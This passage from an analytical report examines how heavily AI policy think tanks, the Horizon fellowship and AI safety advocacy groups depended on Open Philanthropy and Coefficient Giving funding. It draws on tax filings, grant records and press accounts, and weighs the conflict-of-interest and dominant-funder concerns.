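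Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a page in a database built from tax filings, gives Good Ventures an even larger share of RAND's grants, but it is a poor guide to dependence because the database evidently misses most of RAND's private income. It credits the foundation with $39.3 million of the $50 million in grants that it records for RAND between 2020 and 2024, or 79%. RAND reported $116.4 million of non-government gifts and grants in one of those years alone.

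RAND's programme dependence was much higher than its grantee dependence, at least for its newest work. Open Philanthropy let Matheny, who had become RAND's president in July 2022, decide how to spend the gifts. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, he used the April money to start a technology policy training programme and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. Both began with Open Philanthropy's money, so their dependence at launch was probably close to 100%. The $10.5 million gift supported the same two initiatives, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies. RAND's tax return doesn't divide its income by programme, so Open Philanthropy's share of their funding is unknown. A RAND analyst working on catastrophic AI risk in late 2023 could have relied on Open Philanthropy as heavily as an analyst at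 CSET did, while a colleague studying military logistics did not rely on it at all.

### CNAS and the older think tanks

CNAS's first grants from Open Philanthropy for AI were small. Open Philanthropy recommended $116,744 for CNAS researcher Paul Scharre's work on AI and security. Politico dates a grant for Scharre's work to 2020. Another grant, of $101,187, funded a working group on the risks of military AI. Longterm Wiki, a site that collects grant data, dates it to September 2021 in *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI*. The first large grant, awarded in July 2022, was $5.15 million over three years for AI policy and governance, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*. Good Ventures revised the amount in April 2024, so the original award may have been different.

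Good Ventures paid CNAS $1.5 million in the year to June 2023. If CNAS's income was between $10 million and $20 million, a reasonable assumption for a think tank of its size, Open Philanthropy supplied 8% to 15% of it. Losing that money would hurt CNAS but would not threaten its survival.

CNAS's AI work depended more on Open Philanthropy than the think tank as a whole did. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant was worth about $1.7 million a year. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, including salary, office and support staff, that pays for eight or nine people, a large AI policy team by think-tank standards. Open Philanthropy therefore probably paid for most of CNAS's work on AI governance, though calculating a precise share would require the programme's budget.

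Open Philanthropy spent very little on AI at the older general-purpose think tanks. In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures paid Brookings $92,000 for fellowships for AI experts. It paid the Center for Strategic and International Studies $45,000 and the Carnegie Endowment about $26,000, both for technology policy fellows. It also paid Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank, about $101,000 for research on skilled migration and the semiconductor industry. These figures exclude the salaries that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a fellowship programme funded by Open Philanthropy, paid to fellows at RAND, CSET and elsewhere.

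### The specialised institutes

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, worked almost entirely on AI policy. They therefore had little other work across which to spread their funding risk, and Open Philanthropy's share of their total funding was nearly the same as its share of their AI policy funding.

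For 2023 that number is unknown for both. Good Ventures' return for the year to June 2023 lists no grant under either name, but either could still have received Open Philanthropy's money. A new institute often begins inside a larger charity, which receives grants on its behalf. For example, the return lists $1.96 million for Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, as a payment to Rethink Priorities, the charity that hosted it. IAPS also began as a team at Rethink Priorities. Grants from the account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation would not appear on the return either.

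Later grants suggest heavy dependence. According to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, Open Philanthropy supported IAPS in April 2024 and then recommended $11.5 million over two years. That is about $5.8 million a year, more than three times the yearly value of the 2022 grant to CNAS, which has a much wider range of work. It would be surprising if other donors combined gave IAPS as much.

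The table lists the 2023 figures. "Disclosed" figures come from a tax return or grant record, and "estimated" figures depend on an assumption explained above.

| Think tank | Good Ventures payments, year to June 2023 | Total yearly income | Grantee dependence | Programme dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | $19.1 million (disclosed) | $16–20 million (estimated) | About 95%, less if CSET had unpublished income (estimated) | Lower for CyberAI, which Hewlett also funded (share unknown) |
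| RAND | $26.7 million (disclosed) | $467.2 million (disclosed) | 6% (calculated from disclosed figures) | Close to 100% for the new training programme and research fund at launch (estimated) |
| CNAS | $1.5 million (disclosed) | $10–20 million (estimated) | 8–15% (estimated) | Probably most of its AI governance work (estimated) |
| GovAI | None under its own name (disclosed) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but close to grantee dependence |
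| IAPS | None under its own name (disclosed) | Unknown | Unknown, probably high | Unknown, but close to grantee dependence |

### What the think tanks' rules cover

Spokespeople for RAND, CSET and CNAS told Politico that their organisations had safeguards against pressure from donors. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that "strict guidelines" prevented any funder from influencing its analysis or outcomes. On its website, RAND says that it does not advocate for specific policies.

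On the same page, RAND acknowledges that requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its research topics and questions. The rules therefore protect a study's findings but not the choice of what to study. Donations particularly affect that choice because RAND uses them for questions that may be too big, complex or new for its clients to pay for. A donor who paid for ten studies of AI-assisted biological weapons and none of AI in hiring would change what officials read about AI, even if the researchers reported every finding honestly.

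Open Philanthropy let Matheny spend the money as he chose, so its staff didn't commission particular studies and had one less way to interfere. But they did choose Matheny, and Open Philanthropy explained the April gift partly by his record at the intelligence research agency, at CSET and in the White House. Luke Muehlhauser, the programme officer who recommended the gift, had also investigated the 2019 grant that launched CSET under Matheny. Open Philanthropy already knew how Matheny thought and had seen him run a $55 million project, so it had little need to attach conditions.

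CSET's spokesperson, Tessa Baker, made a broader claim than RAND's. She said CSET had "complete and independent discretion" over its research projects and recommendations, which would cover the choice of questions. She also said some CSET researchers emphasised AI's present harms as well as its long-term risks. This is weak evidence of independence, because a funder could be happy for a think tank to cover both.

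CSET had discretion within limits that Open Philanthropy had helped set by funding a centre on security and emerging technology in the first place. The length of its grants protected it for a while. In 2023 CSET had enough money for two more years, so it could publish a report that Open Philanthropy disliked without risking the next year's salaries. This protection weakens as a grant runs out, and a centre that gets nearly all its money from one donor faces the end of most of its funding at the same time.

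CNAS spokesperson Alexa Whaley said the think tank accepted money from a broad range of sources for purposes in keeping with its mission. CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy, so a donor can't buy its endorsement. But its researchers take positions under their own names, and a donor can choose which of them to support. Open Philanthropy supported Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI.

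These rules are meant to stop donors from changing what researchers conclude, but they don't stop donors from choosing researchers they already agree with. The Washington Examiner, in an article critical of the arrangement, conceded that CSET's donors were not necessarily dictating its staff's opinions, since donors often back people who already share their views. It added that, according to some critics, this still gives wealthy donors' preferences more weight in policy debates. That seems right, and the rules would not prevent it even if they worked perfectly.

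Comparing researchers within CSET is one way to look for more direct influence. If Open Philanthropy's money shaped conclusions, the CyberAI researchers, who had Hewlett's support, should have paid more or less attention to catastrophic risks than their colleagues did and made different recommendations. The comparison would be imperfect, since people who study cyberattacks have reasons to worry about different things regardless of funding, but it would be more informative than the think tanks' assurances.

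### Has other money replaced it?

CSET's other published grants were far too small to replace Open Philanthropy's money. Hewlett's $3 million for CyberAI ended in March 2025. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists a further $300,000 over two years from December 2023, and Hewlett Foundation records also list $275,000 for the year from October 2024. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists $250,000 for work on how the federal government could use generative AI, in a grant that ended in February 2025. Even in late 2024, when all these grants overlapped, they were worth about $1.6 million a year. All had ended by the close of 2025, when CSET also expected Open Philanthropy's money to run out. To continue at the same size in 2026, CSET needed either a renewal from Coefficient Giving or new donors giving about nine times what these grants provided at their peak.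 Published grants don't show whether it found either.

RAND's position has barely changed. Government grants made up more than 70% of its revenue in 2024, according to Impala, a database of non-profit finances. Grantable's records imply that Good Ventures made five more payments to RAND, totalling about $12.6 million, after the four in the 2023 return. Open Philanthropy's later gifts included $2.5 million in April 2024 (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*) and the same amount in May 2025 (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*). Open Philanthropy lists the biosecurity gift as $14 million, while Politico reported $10 million, so Open Philanthropy probably added to the gift or paid it in stages.

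Some of the later money went to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Open Philanthropy gave it $6 million, after earlier support in July 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*. In 2025 the centre also received about $1 million from Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*. Tallinn's money makes the centre slightly less dependent on one donor, but he was already the field's second-largest funder, so it doesn't bring in a new kind of supporter.

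CNAS has come to rely on Open Philanthropy for more money. Good Ventures lists a second three-year grant for AI policy and governance, worth $8.3 million. That is about $2.8 million a year, 62% more than the first grant. If it began when the first grant ended, it will fund CNAS's AI work until mid-2028.

GovAI received two grants totalling $3 million in February 2025, three months after its previous support, according to Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*. IAPS's two-year grant from 2025 runs out in 2027. Both institutes will then need to renew or replace a large grant, though they may have more donors to ask if the forecasts of new AI wealth hold.

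## How far did fellowships and advocacy groups depend on the same donors?

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit, trains people with technical expertise and pays them to work in government offices and think tanks. In 2022, its first year, all its income came from Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. This was an even heavier dependence than CSET's, and it drew more criticism because some Horizon fellows worked in Congress. Advocacy groups' funding varied much more. The Future of Life Institute could fund itself from its own capital, while the Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 after failing to find enough donors.

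### Where Horizon's money came from

Remco Zwetsloot, who helped launch CSET and recruit its staff, found that think tanks were rarely willing to hire technical specialists with no policy experience. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), that he had never run a non-profit and had no charity of his own, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate a fellowship as a trial. Horizon grew out of that programme.

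According to Open Philanthropy (2022), the first cohort of 15 fellows cost $2,869,940, which is about $191,000 per fellow. The money covered grants to fellows and some of their hosts, and the cost of running the programme. For the next cohort, the standard package was a $105,000 stipend with up to $21,000 for health care, relocation and professional development. The difference presumably paid for training, staff and some renewals. Ten of the first 15 fellows went to think tanks and other non-profits, three to federal departments and agencies, and two to the Senate.

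By October 2023, Horizon was paying more than a dozen AI fellows, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The three senators who led Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI, had one who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked for two congressional committees, the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and think tanks including RAND.

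Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, would not tell Politico how much it had spent on Horizon fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. Tax filings show the share for 2022. Civic Intelligence's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page built from those filings, puts Horizon's income that year at $11,937,990. Grantable's page of the same name lists $11,837,990 from Good Ventures and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which together equal Horizon's entire income.

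Horizon's public return leaves out donors' names, but its figures support the match with Good Ventures' giving. When charities of Horizon's type calculate how much of their support comes from the public, they count a private donor's gifts only up to 2% of total support. For Horizon in 2022, that limit was $238,760, and it excluded $11,599,230 as the amount above it. The two amounts add up to $11,837,990, exactly what Good Ventures gave.

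| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.9 million | $0.2 million | $11.7 million |
| 2023 | $4.4 million | $4.2 million | $11.9 million |
| 2024 | $13.1 million | $5.2 million | $19.9 million |

Horizon spent almost nothing in 2022, so it still had Good Ventures' money when the 2023 fellows started. It began 2023 with $11.7 million and received another $4.4 million that year. If none of the new money came from Open Philanthropy, and Horizon spent old and new money in proportion, Open Philanthropy paid for about 73% of its work in 2023. If most of the new money also came from Open Philanthropy, the share was close to 100%. Either way, Politico was right about who was paying the fellows, but its figure of nearly $3 million was far below the $14.8 million total of the first-cohort grant and the 2022 gifts.

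Open Philanthropy's share of Horizon's income is much harder to estimate for 2024. About 83% of Horizon's income that year came through two sponsors of donor-advised funds, National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, and their filings don't show whose accounts the money came from. By the same method, Open Philanthropy's share could have fallen to about 35% or stayed near 100%. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Open Philanthropy's launch grants gave Horizon some time, but that it now had to raise money from many sources. The Chronicle named the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation as other supporters. Grantable records only $25,000 from the Amado foundation over two years.

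Grantable also lists $6.5 million to Horizon from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022. That entry can't be right as listed, because other gifts account for all of Horizon's 2022 income and $6.5 million is more than its entire 2023 income. Open Philanthropy's donors used an account at that foundation, so if the payment is real, it may not come from a separate source.

Donor-advised funds also make a charity's support look broader in the tax calculation. Gifts from a fund's sponsor normally count in full as public support, because the sponsor is a public charity. Horizon could therefore pass the one-third test even if only a few donors funded it.

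Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, offered another route to new donors. Its report *Horizon Institute for Public Service* calls Horizon one of the best bets for supporting talent in emerging technology, based on interviews with fellows and people working in US policy. It reports that Horizon had made more than 50 placements and that every fellow who had completed the programme had stayed in policy or public service. By the end of 2024, Horizon had enough money for nearly four years of spending at that year's rate, so even a donor who had supplied most of its money couldn't have closed it quickly by withdrawing.

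### How a non-profit can pay someone who works in government

US law generally bars outside organisations from paying executive-branch employees for their government work, so a privately funded fellowship needs an exception. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 provides one by letting federal agencies borrow staff from state and local governments, universities and some non-profits that provide services to governments.

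The agency must first accept the non-profit as eligible. The agency, the non-profit and the worker then sign a written agreement that sets out the job, its length and who pays. An assignment can last two years and be extended by up to two more. The worker usually stays on the non-profit's payroll but takes instructions from agency managers and must follow the main federal conflict-of-interest laws. The agency may reimburse all, some or none of the salary. The government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary, whereas Horizon offers hosts a fellow whose pay is already covered.

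Politico reported that the 1970 Act also lets non-profits pay fellows on Capitol Hill. That is doubtful, because the Act covers federal agencies and only a few legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress. Congressional offices take privately paid fellows under each chamber's own ethics rules. Anyone who works full-time for a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year without being a government employee must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. Under House ethics guidance, participants in educational fellowships may receive outside salaries, but offices should not give them duties that benefit the sponsor.

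Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* describes the programme for the 2023 cohort, with ten weeks of part-time training for people heading to agencies and think tanks and three weeks of full-time training for people heading to Congress. Candidates then interviewed with possible hosts. Agencies and think tanks had two months to accept them, and congressional offices had three weeks. Anyone still without a host had to leave the programme, though all 15 finalists in the first cohort found one.

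In its description of the first round, Open Philanthropy said it would pay some fellows directly through a scholarship grant and others through a think tank or partner organisation, depending on what the host required. A fellow's pay might therefore come from an organisation other than the original donor.

### Other fellowships, and who pays for them

Zwetsloot and Levine told Politico that other groups also paid for technology fellows in Congress, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society. AAAS has placed scientists in Congress since the 1970s. Dozens of scientific and engineering societies each sponsor one or two of its congressional fellows, while federal agencies cover most of the cost of the fellows they host. No single donor could end the whole programme by withdrawing, but sponsors can still have an interest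 in policy, as a chemistry society does in how Congress treats chemistry.

TechCongress is a closer match for Horizon because it places technologists in congressional offices and relies mostly on foundation grants. It is also a younger and smaller programme. Open Philanthropy noted that TechCongress received seven placement offers for each fellow in 2020, and that 100 offices had been interested in 30 AAAS congressional fellows in 2019. Lawmakers evidently wanted such staff before Horizon existed, and candidates with several offers could choose where to work.

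However, the comparison groups weren't fully separate from Horizon. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* records payments by Horizon of $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to the TechCongress Foundation and $150,000 to AAAS. These may have paid for training or for the salaries of Horizon's own fellows, since its congressional track had always relied on an outside partner. Such sums are trivial for AAAS but could matter to an organisation the size of TechCongress.

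AAAS also took money from companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, to help place a small group of AI specialists in Congress in 2023. Those sponsors sold the products that Congress was considering regulating, which is a more direct conflict of interest than anything in Horizon's case. This doesn't excuse Horizon, but it suggests that critics should look at the rules for all such fellowships.

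### Did the fellowship create a conflict of interest?

Tim Stretton, who worked on congressional oversight at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. He said they should not draft laws or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. Open Philanthropy's description of the programme listed drafting laws and educating lawmakers among the likely duties of congressional fellows.

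Stretton's stronger accusation, that the AI industry was inserting its own staff into Congress, rested on Open Philanthropy's links with two AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantmaking, sat on Anthropic's board.

Levine replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic, and that it was "misguided" to think money motivated the funders or their grantees. Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic into his philanthropy. Whether the policies would benefit the companies was also disputed. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench a few large firms because only they could cope with it. Levine argued that rules aimed at the most advanced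 models would burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for licensing, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed it that June, so the companies had no shared position on licensing for Horizon to advance.

The financial conflict therefore looks weak. The policy conflict is harder to dismiss, because a donor can sincerely want a law and still be paying the person who drafts it. Open Philanthropy said publicly that US policy would shape AI and that it wanted to help people who shared its interests enter policy work. By Stretton's standard, this goal is a specific interest even if nobody profits. But if applied consistently, his standard would also bar AAAS fellows sponsored by scientific societies from working on research funding.

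David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said that paying through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask ties to Open Philanthropy. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby using a separate foundation to fund foreign policy staff. The grant for the first cohort was public, as were the names of fellows and their hosts, which counts against deliberate concealment. But Horizon's 2022 return listed no donors, and an office that hired a fellow in 2023 would have had to wait for Good Ventures' filings to learn how much that foundation had given. A rule requiring each fellow to state who paid for the programme would have met most of Skaggs's objection with little effort.

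Zwetsloot defended Horizon by saying that it had no policy goals, did not direct fellows to particular offices and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refused money from donors who appeared to want specific policy outcomes. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Zwetsloot's team were its consultants.

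The recruitment documents weaken the claim about screening. *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, the 2021 call for applicants, described the aim as building a community around US policy and Open Philanthropy's "longtermism-motivated work". Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority. The organisers confirmed in a discussion of the *Technology Policy Fellowship* that the application form asked how candidates' interests and plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals.

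Politico found a document last updated in August 2022 that said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interests in catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. It also said the fellowship valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. The wording about shared interests later disappeared from Horizon's fellowship page. *Apply to the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* (2022), the public call for the second cohort, was more explicit, listing "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's priorities" in AI, biosecurity and other global risks as one of three main criteria.

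The sentence that listed "alignment" as a criterion also listed relevant expertise separately, so alignment must have meant more than knowing about AI or biosecurity. The requirement could still have been easy to meet, and someone can care about catastrophic risks without favouring licences or any other particular law.

Applications for the second cohort closed in September 2022 and placements began in 2023, so its fellows were probably among those in office when Zwetsloot gave his answer. According to Horizon's 2022 tax return, Horizon did the screening itself, which supports Levine's account, but its staff were choosing from people who had answered a call that listed alignment with the donor as a criterion. Horizon may have dropped the criterion by late 2023, and Zwetsloot may have meant that it did not demand a belief. What he told Politico was probably true of Horizon's policy at the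 time, but it did not fully describe how the fellows had been chosen.

There is less evidence about the fellows' work. The offices told Politico that senior staff supervised the fellows and that lawmakers made the decisions. Senator Todd Young's office said that its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had limited involvement in AI policy. A Senate Commerce Committee aide said that the committee's fellow, whom it later hired, had worked mostly on a law about semiconductors and science funding. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on his licensing plan.

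By late 2025 Horizon had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The article's evidence of influence was mainly work on export controls for AI chips, which many effective altruists support. One fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had supported such controls, and another had researched them at the agency that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill that would give US customers priority over foreign buyers for advanced chips.

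Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Many national security specialists also wanted chip controls, so the overlap doesn't show that a fellow changed anyone's mind. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows' views on the controls varied, and some had published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. The party split is good evidence that Horizon wasn't working for one party, but it doesn't show what the fellows thought about catastrophic risk.

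### Advocacy groups with large donors, and without them

The Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022 and another $4 million in April 2023, a month before the centre published its statement on extinction risk. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article, claims that Open Philanthropy provided nearly half of the centre's operating revenue in 2022 and 2023. If so, the centre's operating revenue over the two years was about $19 million.

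That estimate is weak because the article gives no source for it and elsewhere gives $336 million as both Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research and its spending on all causes. The centre also received $6.5 million from FTX in 2022, according to the exchange's bankruptcy lawyers. If all these figures are right, two donors supplied about four-fifths of the centre's money, and one of them, FTX, collapsed before the period was half over. The centre did technical research as well, so these figures don't show who paid for its advocacy.

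The Future of Life Institute already had Buterin's money, so it didn't need Open Philanthropy's approval to call for a pause in 2023. It could also make its own grants to groups that Open Philanthropy was unwilling to support.

A similar calculation isn't possible for four smaller groups, the AI Policy Institute, Encode Justice, PauseAI and the Center for AI Policy, because there are no reliable figures for their income. Their funding is mostly visible only when it comes from foundations, which must list their grants. The AI Policy Institute, founded in 2023, is best known for polls on AI regulation. Polling is expensive and brings in no dues, so the institute probably relied on a few large gifts, though not necessarily from Open Philanthropy.

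Encode Justice, now called Encode, began in 2020 as a student campaign against the use of risk-scoring algorithms in criminal justice. Because it took up catastrophic risks only later, it could approach civil rights and technology-reform funders who had no interest in effective altruism. That would make it less dependent on the usual AI safety donors than a group that worked only on catastrophic risks, though this is an inference from its history.

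PauseAI, a protest movement that started in the Netherlands in 2023, is the most likely of the four to have run on small gifts. It relied heavily on volunteers, so it could operate on a budget that would barely support a Washington office. Holly Elmore, who leads its US branch, has argued that many effective altruist institutions don't want to fund public campaigns for a pause because these could reduce their influence inside AI companies. If she is right, PauseAI relied on small donors partly out of necessity.

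The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the other large funder, usually made smaller grants. Its average AI safety grant was $274,000, about one-nineteenth of the $5.2 million Open Philanthropy gave to the Center for AI Safety. In 2023 the fund gave $250,000 to the Campaign for Responsible AI, enough for one or two staff for a year. A small group could start with a grant of that size but would soon need another donor to grow.

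### What happened to groups the large donors turned down

The Center for AI Policy, founded in Washington in 2023, lobbied for strict rules on advanced AI, including licensing, and published its own draft bill. In May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed publicly for donations, saying that large donors had not filled a gap in its budget. The appeal did not raise enough, and the centre closed later that year.

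Funding a group the size of the Center for AI Policy would have added very little to Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025, so a general shortage of money can't explain the closure. Green-Lowe blamed grantmakers' preference for research over advocacy. That fits the tax rules, which make it easier for foundations to fund research than lobbying. But grantmakers may also have thought that the group was ineffective or that its demands were too ambitious to pass, and we can't tell from the closure which explanation is right.

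The Center for AI Policy had little to fall back on once the large donors declined to fund it. A membership organisation with 20,000 people each giving $50 would raise $1 million a year whatever the grantmakers thought. The centre had no such base of small donors, and two years was very little time to build one.

Reserves can protect a group when its funding drops. Redwood Research, a technical AI safety lab that had received about $25 million from Open Philanthropy, reported income of $10 million in 2023 and only $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It kept working by spending its savings, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. It is unclear from its tax return whether a donor had refused to renew a grant or had paid several years in advance. An advocacy group that raises money one year at a time could not have survived such a drop.

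The article also describes Coordinal Research, an independent AI safety project that asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million and was turned down. Its founder wrote in May 2026 that the field had "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He had been living on his savings through six-month grant cycles. AI companies had also released features similar to his tools, which might have made a second donor hesitate.

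## Can a dominant funder steer its grantees?

There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy ever told a grantee what to conclude. But a dominant funder can shape a field without giving orders. It decides which groups get started, and grantees may keep quiet about opinions they think it would dislike. Its grantees can come to share its blind spots, and all of them suffer if it changes its mind or is involved in a scandal. Some of the evidence for these effects would look the same if the funder had no influence.

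### A market with one buyer

In July 2026 Jack Lewars, who runs an advisory firm for large donors, compared Coefficient Giving's position to a monopsony, a market with many sellers and one buyer. He would rather see a second organisation of the same size than a Coefficient Giving twice as big. He argued that a single programme officer's decision can settle whether a group survives, and that smaller organisations tend to follow the dominant funder's view of what is worth evaluating. He also doubted that one organisation could be good at both $100,000 seed grants and $100 million grants, which call for different speeds and attitudes to risk.

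A dominant funder is loosely like the only employer in a mining town, because a group that can't find funding elsewhere has to care what the funder wants. But the employer hires fewer people so that it can pay them less and keep the difference, whereas a grantmaker makes no such profit.

Lewars's test is whether another funder could become a group's majority funder if the main one withdrew. RAND hardly needs one, because the government pays for most of its work. CNAS would also survive, though its AI programme might not. CSET is a harder case, because replacing half of the $15 million a year it received from Open Philanthropy would take $7.5 million, about a fifth of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to the whole field in 2025. Redwood Research, a technical safety lab that had been living on its savings, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to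 *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). That grant was larger than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire AI safety giving that year.

Lewars wrote that Coefficient Giving gave at least ten times as much as almost any other AI safety funder. The 2025 figures match this except for Longview, which gave about 15% as much as Coefficient Giving. If Longview gives the forecast $350 million in 2026, it could become the majority funder of almost any group in the field.

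Lewars accepted that new grantmakers would hire staff away from the old ones, make worse choices at first and sometimes pay twice for the same work. They would also add little diversity if they hired people who shared the old grantmakers' views. He worried most about the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several funders can pay for a project, the most optimistic one decides whether it goes ahead, so adding funders makes a harmful project more likely to be funded.

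Suppose funders err independently, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one and a 40% chance of rejecting a good one.

| Arrangement | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets none |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 10% | 40% |
| Five funders, any of which can pay | 41% | 1% |
| Five funders that pay only if most approve | 1% | 32% |

Five funders that each decide alone rarely miss a good project, but they fund harmful ones four times as often as a single funder does. Five that follow the majority miss fewer good projects and fund fewer harmful ones than a single funder. This supports Lewars's reply that a handful of large funders should compare notes, and that a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. The improvement depends on the funders making different mistakes, so five organisations that recruited from the same circle of grantmakers would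 get results closer to those in the first row of the table.

Lewars acknowledged that he has an interest in the outcome because he manages a small fund of his own. Much of his evidence comes from global health, where he works, rather than AI policy.

### Which groups get started

The evidence for this kind of influence is strong. CSET and Horizon both started with Open Philanthropy's money. Berger told Smith that safety infrastructure like Redwood's "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Campos and Schiff write that Open Philanthropy's money let it express its strategic preferences through training, conferences, fellowships and new organisations.

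Coefficient Giving has since become more active in deciding what should exist. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 appeal for more staff, its grantmakers describe shifting their attention to gaps for which they had received no good applications. They closed an open call for proposals to make time for this work, which included headhunting. A group that starts this way gets its purpose as well as its budget from the funder.

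But Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantmaker, wrote in late 2024 that the organisation's AI teams spent almost no time advocating particular policies, and that most of their money went to training people and to basic research. He said that grantees often disagreed, and that some pressed for nearly opposite policies. By his account, Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who rejected a basic premise of its work, including some who doubted that AI posed catastrophic risks at all. He also said that it turned down most requests, and that outsiders who guessed why were usually wrong.

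If Muehlhauser is right, Open Philanthropy chose people without choosing their conclusions. But he gave examples rather than a count. One could test his claim by recording every policy grantee's position on a few disputed questions, such as licensing, and comparing the range of views with that among similar experts whom Open Philanthropy had not funded. If the grantees disagreed with each other as much as the unfunded experts did, the charge that the funder selected for certain views would be much weaker.

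The complaint about campaigns to pause AI development is harder to answer. Transformer reported that PauseAI's Holly Elmore has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Muehlhauser's writing suggests another reason. He thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence under conditions close to today's, everyone will probably die or lose power, and he wants people who are sure of this to argue it loudly. But he credits most of the concrete progress, including export controls on chips and the government AI safety institutes, to dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. A funder who believed that would spend little on street protests, regardless of Anthropic's interests.

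Either explanation would account for the refusal. A better test of motive is whether the grantmaker funds work that AI companies dislike, and Muehlhauser says its grantees regularly propose policies that nearly all the leading companies oppose. That weakens the accusation about Anthropic, but PauseAI still has to raise its money elsewhere.

### What grantees leave unsaid

Self-censorship is hard to document because the evidence is what people did not say. Lewars recalled strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. His account is first-hand, but he named no organisation, and a group can ask the question and still go ahead. In an exchange with Muehlhauser, a critic agreed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its critics, but guessed that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz would hurt a group's chances of a grant.

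Muehlhauser's defence was that several grantees, and many senior people working for them, regularly criticised the leading AI companies. A colleague collected examples, although two came from journalists at an outlet that Open Philanthropy had never funded. The examples are relevant to the charge of industry influence because they show that grantees could criticise Anthropic, but they don't show that grantees could criticise Open Philanthropy itself.

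Transformer is better evidence on that point. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, yet Transformer printed Elmore's accusation and warned that Anthropic money could lead to groupthink. But journalists have professional reasons to report such things, and if a think-tank analyst had the same worry and kept quiet, there would be no record of it.

Research on corporate giving suggests a way to look for funder influence. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and colleagues, 2021) compared the grants of US corporate foundations with the comments that companies and non-profits filed on proposed federal rules between 2003 and 2016. Soon after a company's foundation gave to a non-profit, that non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments were more similar to the company's than other non-profits' comments were. Some of this could be selection,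 since companies may give to groups that are about to agree with them. Companies also have profits at stake, while Good Ventures mostly does not. But the method could easily be applied to AI policy groups. Comparing what they told governments before and after their first Open Philanthropy grant would be more informative than Lewars's anecdote or Muehlhauser's examples.

### Blind spots that spread

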